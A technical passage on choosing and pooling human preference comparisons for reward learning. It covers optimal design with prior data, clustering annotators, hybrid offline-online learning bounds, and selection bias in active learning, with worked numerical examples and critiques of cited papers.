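In the mixed setting, the best new queries depend on what the old labels cover. A query that would be excellent for a learner starting from nothing may be nearly useless if the old labels already provide the same information.

Suppose a reward has two weights, and the old comparisons have tested one far more than the other. Let V again be the sum of ψψᵀ over all comparisons, and suppose it is diagonal, with an entry of 100 for the well-tested weight and 4 for the other. The team can make 40 more queries, each with a feature difference of length 1, so each query adds a total of 1 to the two diagonal entries. The error in each weight is proportional to one over the square root of its entry.

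| How the team spends 40 queries | Strong entry | Weak entry | Error in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new queries | 100 | 4 | 0.50 |
| All on the weak direction | 100 | 44 | 0.15 |
| Split evenly | 120 | 24 | 0.20 |
| In the old proportions | 138.5 | 5.5 | 0.42 |

A learner that ignored the old data would split its queries evenly. A learner that drew more queries at random from the same source would repeat the old proportions, so only one query in 26 would test the weak direction. At that rate, the learner would need 1,040 queries to raise the weak entry to 44.

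The even split does much better than random queries, and its disadvantage relative to the best plan shrinks as the budget grows. With 200 new queries, the best plan uses 96 to bring the weak entry up to 100 and divides the other 104 equally, so both entries reach 152 and the worst error is 0.08. The even split brings the entries to 200 and 104, with a worst error of 0.10. Knowing what the old data cover therefore helps most when the new budget is small compared with the imbalance.

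### Extending an existing design

Statisticians worked on this problem long before reward models existed. In 1970, Covey-Crump and Silvey published a paper on optimal regression designs (plans of measurements) with previous observations. Mayer and Hendrickson (1973), in *A Method for Constructing an Optimal Regression Design After an Initial Set*, gave a simple procedure for a case close to the example above. They capped the sum of the squared inputs, which suits experiments where the cost of an observation grows with the square of its inputs. In the example, that sum is 40 for the 40 queries of length 1.

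The plan for 200 queries also follows a known pattern. In *Optimal Data Augmentation Strategies for Additive-Models*, Heiberger, Bhaumik and Holland (1993) construct new points that first make the smaller eigenvalues equal and then raise them together.

With many features, it is easier to add points one at a time. TIBCO's software manual *D- and A-Optimal Designs* describes a method from Dykstra (1971) that repeatedly picks, from a list of candidates, the point that most improves the chosen criterion. The manual's version starts with an empty design, but the same search can start from the matrix of an old dataset. Under D-optimality, the best next point for a linear regression is the one with the largest ψᵀV⁻¹ψ, the same score that some rules for preference queries use. *The Sequential Generation of D-Optimum Experimental Designs* (Wynn, 1970) shows that a given initial design converges to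 a D-optimal one as such points are added. In the two-direction example, a query about the weak direction scores 1/4 at first and one about the strong direction scores 1/100. After 39 queries about the weak direction, another still scores 1/43, so the rule chooses the weak direction for all 40 queries.

*Optimal static and sequential design* (Ford, 1976) explains that an experimenter can plan every measurement for a linear regression in advance, but that yes-or-no answers generally call for a sequential procedure. Using V for preference queries avoids this difficulty.

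Ford also describes E-optimality, the statistical term for making the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. This is the goal behind the last column of the table.

### Borrowing other people's comparisons

Old preference data often combine labels from people who want different things, a problem that the classical work on designs didn't have to consider. Liu and colleagues address this problem together with the choice of new queries. In their setting, each user has a fixed set of comparisons and belongs to one of several groups, whose members share the same reward weights. The groups and their number are unknown. The goal is to find a good policy for one test user, who may have too few comparisons to learn from alone, but pooling everyone's comparisons would mix incompatible preferences.

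The learner begins by fitting weights to each user's comparisons separately. Around each estimate it puts a confidence interval whose radius is of the order of

√d / (κ√λ)

where d is the number of features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of that user's V (with a constant added to its diagonal), and κ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. The theory limits reward gaps to 2, which makes κ about 0.105.

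The radius depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalue, so collecting many labels does not guarantee a small radius. If someone answers 1,000 versions of the same question, the interval stays wide because those answers give no information about the other weights.

The learner links two users if

distance between their estimates < γ̂ − α(radius₁ + radius₂)

Here γ̂ is a threshold, and a larger α makes the test stricter. Suppose γ̂ = 0.5, α = 1, and two users' estimates are 0.2 apart. If both radii are 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the learner links the users. Their true weights then differ by at most 0.4 if both intervals are correct. If both radii are 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.1 and the users stay separate. Earlier methods for grouping users usually began with everyone linked and deleted links as evidence came in. Liu and colleagues begin with no links because users with little data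 would otherwise stay linked by default.

Once it has found the links, the learner pools the test user's comparisons with those of everyone directly linked to that person, and fits the weights again. It then chooses a policy by its estimated reward minus a penalty for relying on directions that the pooled data cover poorly. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall, compared with the best policy for this user, is at most of the order of

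√d × (1 + γ̂√N_W) / √λ

where λ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the pooled matrix, and N_W is the number of pooled comparisons from users whose preferences actually differ from the test user's. The 1 in the brackets represents noise in the answers, and γ̂√N_W represents bias from the wrong people's data. If γ̂ is 0.1 and N_W is 400, the brackets come to 3. Pooling then has to raise the smallest eigenvalue more than ninefold before it improves the bound.

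If the threshold is no larger than the smallest real difference between groups, N_W is zero with high probability. Nobody knows that difference in advance, so Liu and colleagues give two ways to estimate it from the data. They recommend the lower estimate when pooling the wrong people would do serious harm, for example when annotators come from different regions. The higher estimate suits users who have few comparisons each but fairly similar preferences.

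The theory is of little help to users with gaps in their own data, though. If a user has fewer comparisons than there are features, at least one direction is untested, and the smallest eigenvalue is the constant on the diagonal. Under the conditions of the proof, the full formula then gives a radius of at least 3, while the theory allows any two users' weights to differ by at most 2. A threshold low enough to separate any users would therefore leave this user without links. Borrowed comparisons can make the estimates more precise, but the guarantee doesn't cover using them to fill gaps in the test user's own data.

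### How much a chosen query is worth

After pooling, the learner may put N new queries to the test user. Each time, it picks the prompt and the two responses with the largest value of ψᵀV⁻¹ψ. This is Wynn's rule, with the pooled comparisons as the initial design. The bound on the shortfall becomes

√d × (1 + γ̂√N_W) / √(λ_N + N/d)

where λ_N is the smallest eigenvalue after the new queries. With no new queries, this is the same as the earlier bound. New queries improve it through the extra term N/d and by raising the smallest eigenvalue.

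The rise in the smallest eigenvalue depends on how many directions are weak, a number Liu and colleagues call d*. With the eigenvalues ordered from smallest to largest, d* is the smallest k for which eigenvalue k + 1 exceeds the first eigenvalue by at least N/k, rounded up. If no k below d meets this condition, d* equals d. They prove that N chosen queries raise the smallest eigenvalue by at least N/d*, rounded down. In the two-direction example, the eigenvalues differ by 96 and N is 40, so d* is 1 and the smallest eigenvalue rises by 40.

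This is the basis for their claim that one chosen query can be worth up to d ordinary ones. An ordinary query from a balanced source spreads its information over all d directions, so on average it adds 1/d to the weakest. If only one direction is weak, a chosen query adds 1 to it, which makes it worth d ordinary queries. With ten weak directions, it is worth d/10.

The advantage can exceed d if the ordinary queries favour the strong directions. In the two-direction example, d is 2, but one chosen query is worth 26 drawn in the old proportions. Liu and colleagues also have a result for this case, in which a chosen query is worth more when an ordinary query gives less information about the weakest direction.

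A language model's features make the condition much harder to satisfy. With 768 features and 500 new queries, d* is 1 only if a single direction is weak and all the others are at least 500 ahead of it. If all 768 directions are equally weak, the guaranteed rise is zero because there are fewer queries than directions, and the extra term N/d is only 0.65.

The whole bound is also of little use at this scale. Under the theory's assumptions, no policy can fall short by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if λ_N + N/d exceeds d/4, or 192. The squared length of ψ is at most 4, so reaching 192 would take about 37,000 comparisons even if they were perfectly balanced, without counting the constants that the formula omits.

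Pooling also complicates the choice of queries, because V counts a linked user's comparison as if the test user had answered it. Suppose only 5 of the strong direction's 100 units come from the test user, and the linked users' weight in that direction is 0.4 higher than the test user's. The pooled estimate is then about 0.38 too high. But V implies an error of only 0.10, so the learner still uses all 40 queries on the weak direction.

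The learner sets the links between users before it makes its first query, so new answers don't correct wrong links either. It could recheck the links as answers arrive, or give linked users' comparisons less weight in V when choosing queries, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm does neither.

### The Reddit and synthetic experiments

Liu and colleagues tested their methods on a dataset of Reddit posts, each with two machine-written summaries and a record of which one an annotator preferred. They drew 1,000 comparisons from each of the 42 annotators, out of 76, who had labelled more than 1,000 pairs. They also simulated 40 users in eight groups, with 1,000 comparisons per user. Members of the same group differed slightly. Both datasets had 768 features, and every result is an average of 20 runs.

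Nobody knows the best policy for a real annotator, so the researchers fitted reward weights to the full Reddit dataset and treated the resulting policy as the best. A shortfall of zero therefore means the learner has done as well as it would have with all the data, but the annotators might still dislike the summaries it picks.

On Reddit, pooling alone gave a shortfall 86.2% lower than using each user's own comparisons and 82.8% lower than combining everyone's comparisons. On the synthetic data, its shortfall was 95.1% lower than with everyone's comparisons, but only 3.4% lower than with the user's own. Using only the user's own comparisons was clearly worse when data were scarce, but became competitive once the learner had more than 80% of those comparisons.

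To test active querying, the researchers gave the learner 20% of the data and then let it make 500 queries. One baseline added randomly chosen pairs to the same initial data. The other, APO, also chooses pairs the labels have not covered, but it started with no data. On Reddit, the new method's shortfall was 87.6% lower than APO's and 57.5% lower than the random baseline's. On the synthetic data, it was 58.7% lower than APO's and 18.0% lower than the random baseline's.

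APO's result mostly measures the value of the initial data. In a space of 768 features, its 500 queries leave at least 268 directions untested. If the reported percentages all refer to the same stage of training, setting APO's shortfall to 100 gives these figures:

| Method | Reddit | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen queries, no initial data (APO) | 100 | 100 |
| Initial data and random queries | 29 | 50 |
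| Initial data and chosen queries | 12 | 41 |

Random queries added to the initial data did much better than chosen queries without that data. Only the difference between the last two rows isolates the effect of query selection, since both methods start with the same pooled comparisons.

Selection helped much less on the synthetic data, probably because random queries already covered the feature directions fairly evenly. The researchers drew every feature difference from a distribution that is equally wide in all directions. Real summaries probably differ much more in some directions than in others, so a selection rule has more uneven coverage to correct.

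However, neither baseline shows whether considering the old data helps when choosing new queries. Random additions correspond to the old proportions in the two-direction example, where the worst error was 0.42. The even split is a stronger alternative, with an error of 0.20. To test against it, the researchers would need a learner that chooses queries as if V were empty, then fits the reward to the old and new labels together. Some of the 57.5% improvement on Reddit might come from asking about varied pairs of summaries, which such a learner would also do.

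The settings that produced the links are also unclear. With 20% of the data, each user has 200 comparisons for 768 features, so by the theorem's formula no useful threshold would link any users. The successful pooling in the experiments must have used settings outside the theorem's conditions, such as narrower confidence intervals.

Liu and colleagues don't explain where the answers to the new Reddit queries came from, which is a bigger uncertainty. Their rule can pick any prompt and any two responses, but the dataset records an annotator's answers only for pairs they saw. The learner may have chosen from the 800 or so unused comparisons in an annotator's sample. The answers would then be human, but there would be little room for selection, because a random 500 would share, on average, more than 300 comparisons with any chosen 500.

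Alternatively, the researchers may have simulated the answers from the weights they had fitted to the full dataset. The answers would then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the researchers would have measured the shortfall against the best policy under those same weights. This would make the task easier than learning from a person. Either way, no annotator answered a new question, so the experiment gives no evidence about how well someone would answer 500 comparisons chosen for being unlike the earlier ones, which would take more than eight hours at a minute each.

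### Directions that no available pair can test

The result about the smallest eigenvalue holds only if there are feature differences in every direction, but whatever left the old data with little information in one direction may limit the new queries too.

Two different collections can produce the matrix with entries of 100 and 4. In one, 100 comparisons have a feature difference of (1, 0) and four have (0, 1). In the other, half of the 104 comparisons have a difference of (0.98, 0.20) and half have (0.98, −0.20). If new pairs come from the same source as the old ones, about one in 26 tests the weak direction in the first case, so a learner that generates 1,040 unlabelled pairs can expect to find 40 to ask about. In the second case, every pair tests the weak direction by the same small amount. Any 40 queries raise its entry only to about 5.5, and if they are split unequally between the two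 differences, the smallest eigenvalue is lower than that.

The team can tell whether a selection rule will help by examining the candidate pairs, but not from V, which is the same for both collections. Examining the pairs requires only computation, because each pair's ψ is known before anyone labels it.

Heiberger and colleagues build limits of this kind into their method by keeping new points inside a permitted region. The number of points they recommend depends on how good the old design is and how tight the limits are. In *Marginally restricted sequential D-optimal designs*, López-Fidalgo, Martín-Martín and Wiens (2008) consider experiments in which some variables arrive one at a time and the experimenter can choose only the others. Similarly, when a chatbot's prompts come from users, the learner can choose only the responses.

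When the available differences are limited, the selection rule may never choose a query in the weakest direction. Suppose the pool contains pairs with a difference of (1, 0) and pairs with a difference of (0, 0.1). If V has diagonal entries of 100 and 4, ψᵀV⁻¹ψ is 0.01 for the first kind of pair and 0.0025 for the second. The learner would therefore use all 40 queries on the strong direction, and the smallest eigenvalue would stay at 4.

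This does little harm unless a later model writes responses that differ more in the weak direction.

The weak directions may also have little effect on people's preferences. Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features that vary most, to reduce the Reddit features from 768 to as few as 100. This made no noticeable difference to how well their pooling method performed. They explain that the discarded components contribute little to predicting preferences. Old comparisons also tend to test components that vary little the least, so a learner that tries to raise the smallest eigenvalue would use many of its queries on them.

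Weighting each direction by its importance to the policy, as Han and colleagues do, can reverse the ranking in the two-direction example. Suppose the strong direction is 100 times as important as the weak one, and define the loss as the sum of each direction's importance divided by its entry. Putting all 40 queries on the weak direction gives a loss of 100/100 + 1/44, or 1.02. Keeping the old proportions gives 0.90, and an even split gives 0.88. The best plan puts 31 queries on the strong direction and nine on the weak one, for a loss of 0.84.

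If the directions were equally important, using all 40 queries on the weak direction would still be best. A learner adding queries to an old dataset therefore needs both the old V and an estimate of what the policy depends on.

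## When old comparisons help a learner that can still ask

An old dataset can replace most of the new queries a learner would otherwise need, or almost none of them. The deciding quantity is coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, turn it into an exchange rate between old and new data. Their learner has N₀ recorded trajectories with numerical rewards and can collect N₁ more. They prove that its final policy falls short of the best one by an amount of the order of

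1 / √(N₀/C + N₁)

The coefficient C compares two uncertainties. If the old data leave the value of the best policy ten times as uncertain as the value of the policy that collected them, C is 10², or 100, and each old trajectory counts as a hundredth of a new one. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate on every problem.

Suppose a learner would need 12,000 trajectories without old data, and it has 10,000 old ones. If the best policy collected them, C is 1 and the learner needs only 2,000 new trajectories. If good behaviour is rare in them and C is 100, they replace only 100 new trajectories, so the learner still needs 11,900.

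The same contrast arises with a chatbot that should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. If a fifth of the old responses did so, the old labels already show how much people like it. If none did, even 10,000 labels contain no information about it, so the learner has to generate such responses and ask people to judge them.

With comparisons, the good responses also have to appear next to worse ones. In Pace and colleagues' tests, the learner gained little from a dataset of purely optimal behaviour because the trajectories were too alike, although such a dataset would have the ideal C of 1 by Huang and colleagues' measure.

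Huang and colleagues also consider the reward lost during learning, which matters if real users see the trial responses. Old data from the best policy hardly reduce this loss, because the learner still has to try other options to make sure that none is better. In one simulation, a learner with such data lost slightly more reward than one with no old data. Old data on poor options are more useful, since the learner can avoid trying those options on users.

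### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, treat the case where both the old and the new data are comparisons. Their method, HPO, extends DPO. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt at random, and generate one response with the current policy and one with a sampling policy based on earlier rounds.
2. Have a person label the pair, and add it to the new labels.
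3. Draw γ comparisons at random from the old dataset.
4. Run DPO on all the new labels and these γ old ones, with an extra term that lowers the probability of responses the sampling policy already tends to write.

The extra term pushes the policy towards less familiar responses. HPO has no selection rule that ranks pairs, so it steers its queries only indirectly. γ sets the influence of the old data. With γ at 500, old comparisons make up ten-elevenths of the training data after 50 new labels and one-eleventh after 5,000. If γ is 0, HPO ignores the old data and becomes an existing online method called XPO. At the end, HPO returns whichever of its policies scores best on the true objective, which a team can't compute and would have to estimate.

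For rewards that are linear in d known features, Bose and colleagues prove that a learner with only old or only new comparisons can fall short by at least the order of d/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For HPO with T new labels, they give a rate of

√(d × d_hyb / T)

where d_hyb is the number of directions that the old data cover poorly. If d is 100 and d_hyb is 4, HPO would need 25 times fewer new labels than purely online learning. This fits the earlier two-direction example, in which the best plan spent no queries on the well-tested weight.

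However, the rate can't be right in every case, because it doesn't depend on the number of old comparisons. Bose and colleagues measure coverage by the average information per comparison. By that measure, if 100 old comparisons each test a different one of 100 features, they cover every direction once T is large. Then d_hyb and the predicted shortfall are both 0, although one noisy answer per feature gives very little information. The proof treats the terms for well-covered directions as negligible. But with γ equal to T and features of the size the theory assumes, each term is at least about 1.4, so together they are again of order d. The steps shown therefore don't rule out the purely online rate of d/√T.

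The experiment is more encouraging. It used a synthetic problem with 100 features and 500 possible responses, and gave HPO 500 old comparisons of responses from the starting policy. Methods that learned only from those comparisons did poorly. HPO did better than every baseline at the same total number of labels. The total included old labels, so HPO with 250 new labels was compared with online methods that had 750. Old data can evidently help even when they are too poor to train on alone. But coverage wouldn't make an old label more useful than a new one, so part of HPO's advantage may come from how the methods were trained. Bose and colleagues did not test HPO on a language model.

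### A proven gain and a proven limit

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) proves that combining old and new data can work better than using either alone. In its example, a learner faces two situations with three possible actions in each. In the first, the best action is only slightly better than the others, so identifying it takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, where ε is the shortfall the learner will accept. In the second, a few trials are enough. The old data are sufficient to identify the best action in the first situation but contain only one of the three actions in the second, so the learner still needs a few new trials there.

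Let ε be the target error. With only the old data, the learner's error may be on the order of √ε. With only new data, it needs on the order of 1/ε² trials to reach the target, and with both it needs at most on the order of 1/ε^(8/5). If ε is 0.01 and we ignore constants, the old data alone may leave an error of 0.1, ten times the target. New data alone take 10,000 trials, and the combination takes at most about 1,600. Most of those 1,600 trials are for learning how to reach the situations that need exploring, which a learner that can choose its prompts directly wouldn't have to do.

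Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, seem to prove the opposite. With n old data points and m new ones, they show that on the hardest problems the shortfall is, in the simplest case, at least of the order of

the smaller of √(Cd/n) and √(d/m)

Here d measures how complicated the reward function can be, and C again measures poor coverage, though they define it differently. A good method achieves the first term using only the old data, and the second using only the new data. They conclude that mixing old and new data has no benefit in the worst case.

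Constant factors explain part of the conflict. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the sum N₀/C + N₁ is at most twice its larger part, so mixing reduces the shortfall by at most a factor of √2 compared with the better source. This gain does not appear in a theorem that ignores constants. The saving in labels can still be large. If reaching the target takes 2,000 new labels and the old data are equivalent to 1,900, the learner needs only 100 new labels, even though the old data alone would miss the target by less than 3%.

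Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's gain is larger than a constant factor, so it needs another explanation. The worst-case bound measures coverage with a single coefficient, set by the worst gap in the data. Their old data omit some actions that might be best, so by this coefficient the data are useless. But learning is easy in that gap, and the old data cover the part where learning is hard. The worst-case bound doesn't reflect this benefit because it must also hold for problems where the data are thin where learning is hard.

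*Policy Finetuning* (2021) proves an earlier limit of the same kind for a learner that can run a reference policy close to the best one. The learner needs a number of trials proportional to the smaller of C and the number of actions. With ten actions, the reference policy therefore reduces the number of trials if C is 3, but not if C is 50. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano point out that every run of the reference policy counts towards this total, so the learner gets no additional data from it. *Policy Finetuning* also gives a hybrid algorithm that outperforms both purely offline and purely online learning when the reference policy covers the best one only up to a certain time step.

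A team rarely knows C in advance. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's hybrid method avoids this problem by training one policy on the old data and another with half the new trials, then using the other half to test which is better. With 500 new comparisons, a team could use 250 for training and 250 to compare the two policies' responses, measuring the win rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. This protects against useless old data but loses any gain from combining the sources.

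All these results except HPO's concern numerical rewards. They carry over to comparisons in outline, with coverage measured on the differences between responses.

Old comparisons may also be enough to find a good policy but not to verify that it is good. Suppose one style of response wins nearly every old comparison, while another never appears. A cautious learner picks the winning style, which may be the right choice, but confirming this requires queries about the other style. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano show that verifying a policy requires broader coverage than finding one. The learner needs some information about every policy, although it can stop exploring a clearly inferior one early. The number of new queries therefore depends partly on whether the team needs evidence that it can stop querying.

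### Old annotators and the present user

So far, the old and new data have described the same reward. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The learner forms its initial belief about the reward from old comparisons, then receives numerical ratings, for example from one particular user. It uses posterior sampling, drawing one plausible reward function from its current belief, picking the option that this function scores highest, and updating the belief with the rating.

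The benefit depends on the old annotators' deliberateness and knowledgeability, which together make up their competence. Deliberateness, which is the same as Barnett and colleagues' consistency β, determines how often they make careless mistakes. Knowledgeability, λ, describes how close the annotators' own weights are to the true ones. Each weight differs from its true value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1/λ. Collecting more labels averages out careless mistakes but not errors in the weights, because the annotators use the same weights for every answer. Agnihotri and colleagues note that λ can also describe how well a general population's preferences match one user's.

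In simulations with ten options and four features, five old comparisons from a mediocre annotator reduced the reward lost during learning by 25 to 50%. The method still beat its baselines when the researchers gave it wrong values of β or λ, though by less. They also tested whether it could work while estimating β from the old data, but in that test they set λ so high that the annotators' weights were almost exactly right. Estimating λ is harder, because old comparisons can show what the annotators wanted but not how far the present user differs from them.

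The same model shows when old comparisons do harm. Suppose 1,000 old comparisons test one weight, each with a feature difference of 1 and options that are nearly tied. The old annotators' weight typically differs from the user's by 0.4, which makes λ 2.5. If the user also answers comparisons of this kind, the typical error in the user's weight is:

| New labels from the user | New labels only | Old labels pooled as if the user's own | Old labels discounted |
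|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Pooling the old and new comparisons helps slightly when the learner has 20 new labels. From about 26 new labels onwards, the learner does better without the old data. A learner that allows for the typical difference of 0.4 never does worse with the old data than without it. But for that learner, all 1,000 old comparisons are worth about 24 of the user's own, and a million would be worth only 25.

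Changing the instructions has the same effect. If a company tells its annotators to put safety first and later tells them to reward helpfulness, the two sets of labels imply different weights even if the same people supplied both.

### Confidence from outdated responses

Old comparisons can mislead a learner even if the annotators and their instructions stay the same. Suppose people like responses of about 200 words, with a reward of −((length − 200)/100)². An early model wrote responses of 50 to 150 words. In that range longer responses are better, and one of 150 words beats one of 50 by 2 points. A reward model that is linear in length learns to add 2 points per 100 words. A later model writes responses of 300 to 500 words. The reward model predicts that a 500-word response beats a 300-word one by 4 points and that people will prefer it 98% of the time, but the 300-word response is actually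 better by 8 points.

Many selection rules would leave this mistake uncorrected. If length is measured in hundreds of words, 1,000 old comparisons of 50 against 150 words give length an entry of 1,000 in V. The new pair differs by 2 in length, so its score ψᵀV⁻¹ψ is 0.004. A pair that differs by 1 on a feature with an entry of only 4 scores 0.25, so the learner asks about that pair instead. Rules that include the factor p(1 − p) rank the misjudged pair even lower, because its predicted probability p is close to 0 or 1.

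A small check would expose the error. The team could ask people about 20 random pairs from the current model on which the reward model is 98% confident. If that confidence were justified, people would disagree with five or more of the predictions in fewer than one in 25,000 such checks.

Bai and colleagues' controlled test at Anthropic showed that newer comparisons were worth adding, but not whether the older ones, on responses from earlier models, still helped. To find out, the team would also have had to train a model on the newer comparisons alone.

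### Pooling chosen and random comparisons

Actively chosen comparisons can also distort a pooled dataset. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, explain that a model normally learns by minimising its average loss on the labelled data, which is used to estimate its average loss over all cases. Active learning over-represents unusual cases, so the two averages differ.

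Suppose 1% of prompts are urgent requests. People prefer shorter answers for these, with a true weight on length of −1, and longer answers for all other prompts, with a true weight of 1. A team has 1,000 old comparisons on random prompts, 10 of them urgent, and selects 500 more, 400 of them urgent. Urgent requests now make up 27% of the data. If the reward model has only one weight for length, and the two answers in every pair differ in length by 1 unit, the fitted weight is about 0.43. With the real mix of prompts, it would be 0.98.

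If the reward model can use a separate weight for each kind of prompt, this bias disappears, because each weight depends only on the labels for its own kind of prompt. More generally, if the model describes people's choices correctly, choosing which pairs to label doesn't bias the weights in the long run. Farquhar and colleagues note that MacKay dismissed the problem in 1992 on Bayesian grounds, and that his argument would need the model to be correct.

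Their correction gives each label a weight of

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where N is the size of the pool, M the total number of labels, m the position of this label in the sequence, and q the probability with which the learner picked it. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, a first pick that was five times as likely as under random choice gets a weight of 0.28. One that was a fifth as likely gets 4.6. The correction removes the bias only if every unlabelled item has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-scoring pair breaks this condition, but the learner can meet it by occasionally picking at random.

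Farquhar and colleagues tested the correction on ordinary prediction tasks. In linear regression, the unweighted fit leaned towards the unusual points, and reweighting brought it close to the fit on the whole pool. Reweighting also removed the bias for neural networks that classified images, but the models performed about as well as before or slightly worse. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A large network overfits, which makes its training loss too low, while the chosen examples are harder than average, which raises that loss. Reweighting removes only the second error, so it no longer offsets the first.

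For preference learning, this suggests that reweighting is most useful for a simple reward model with plenty of labels, and least useful when a team fine-tunes a whole language model on a few thousand. It could help a linear layer on frozen features a lot or only a little, because such a layer can also overfit, for example with 2,000 features and 500 labels.

Farquhar and colleagues studied only actively chosen data. To correct the bias in a pooled dataset, the team would also need to know how likely each old comparison was to be included, and few teams keep such records. The correction may matter less here anyway, because old comparisons of an outdated model's responses don't represent the cases where the model will be used. Farquhar and colleagues expect the correction to be less important when there is such a mismatch, which tends to be the larger source of error.

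In evaluation, overfitting no longer offsets the bias from active selection if the test labels played no part in training. A team that tests its reward model on actively chosen comparisons will tend to overestimate the model's error, because the learner picked hard cases. Reweighting those comparisons takes almost no extra work, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will usually help.
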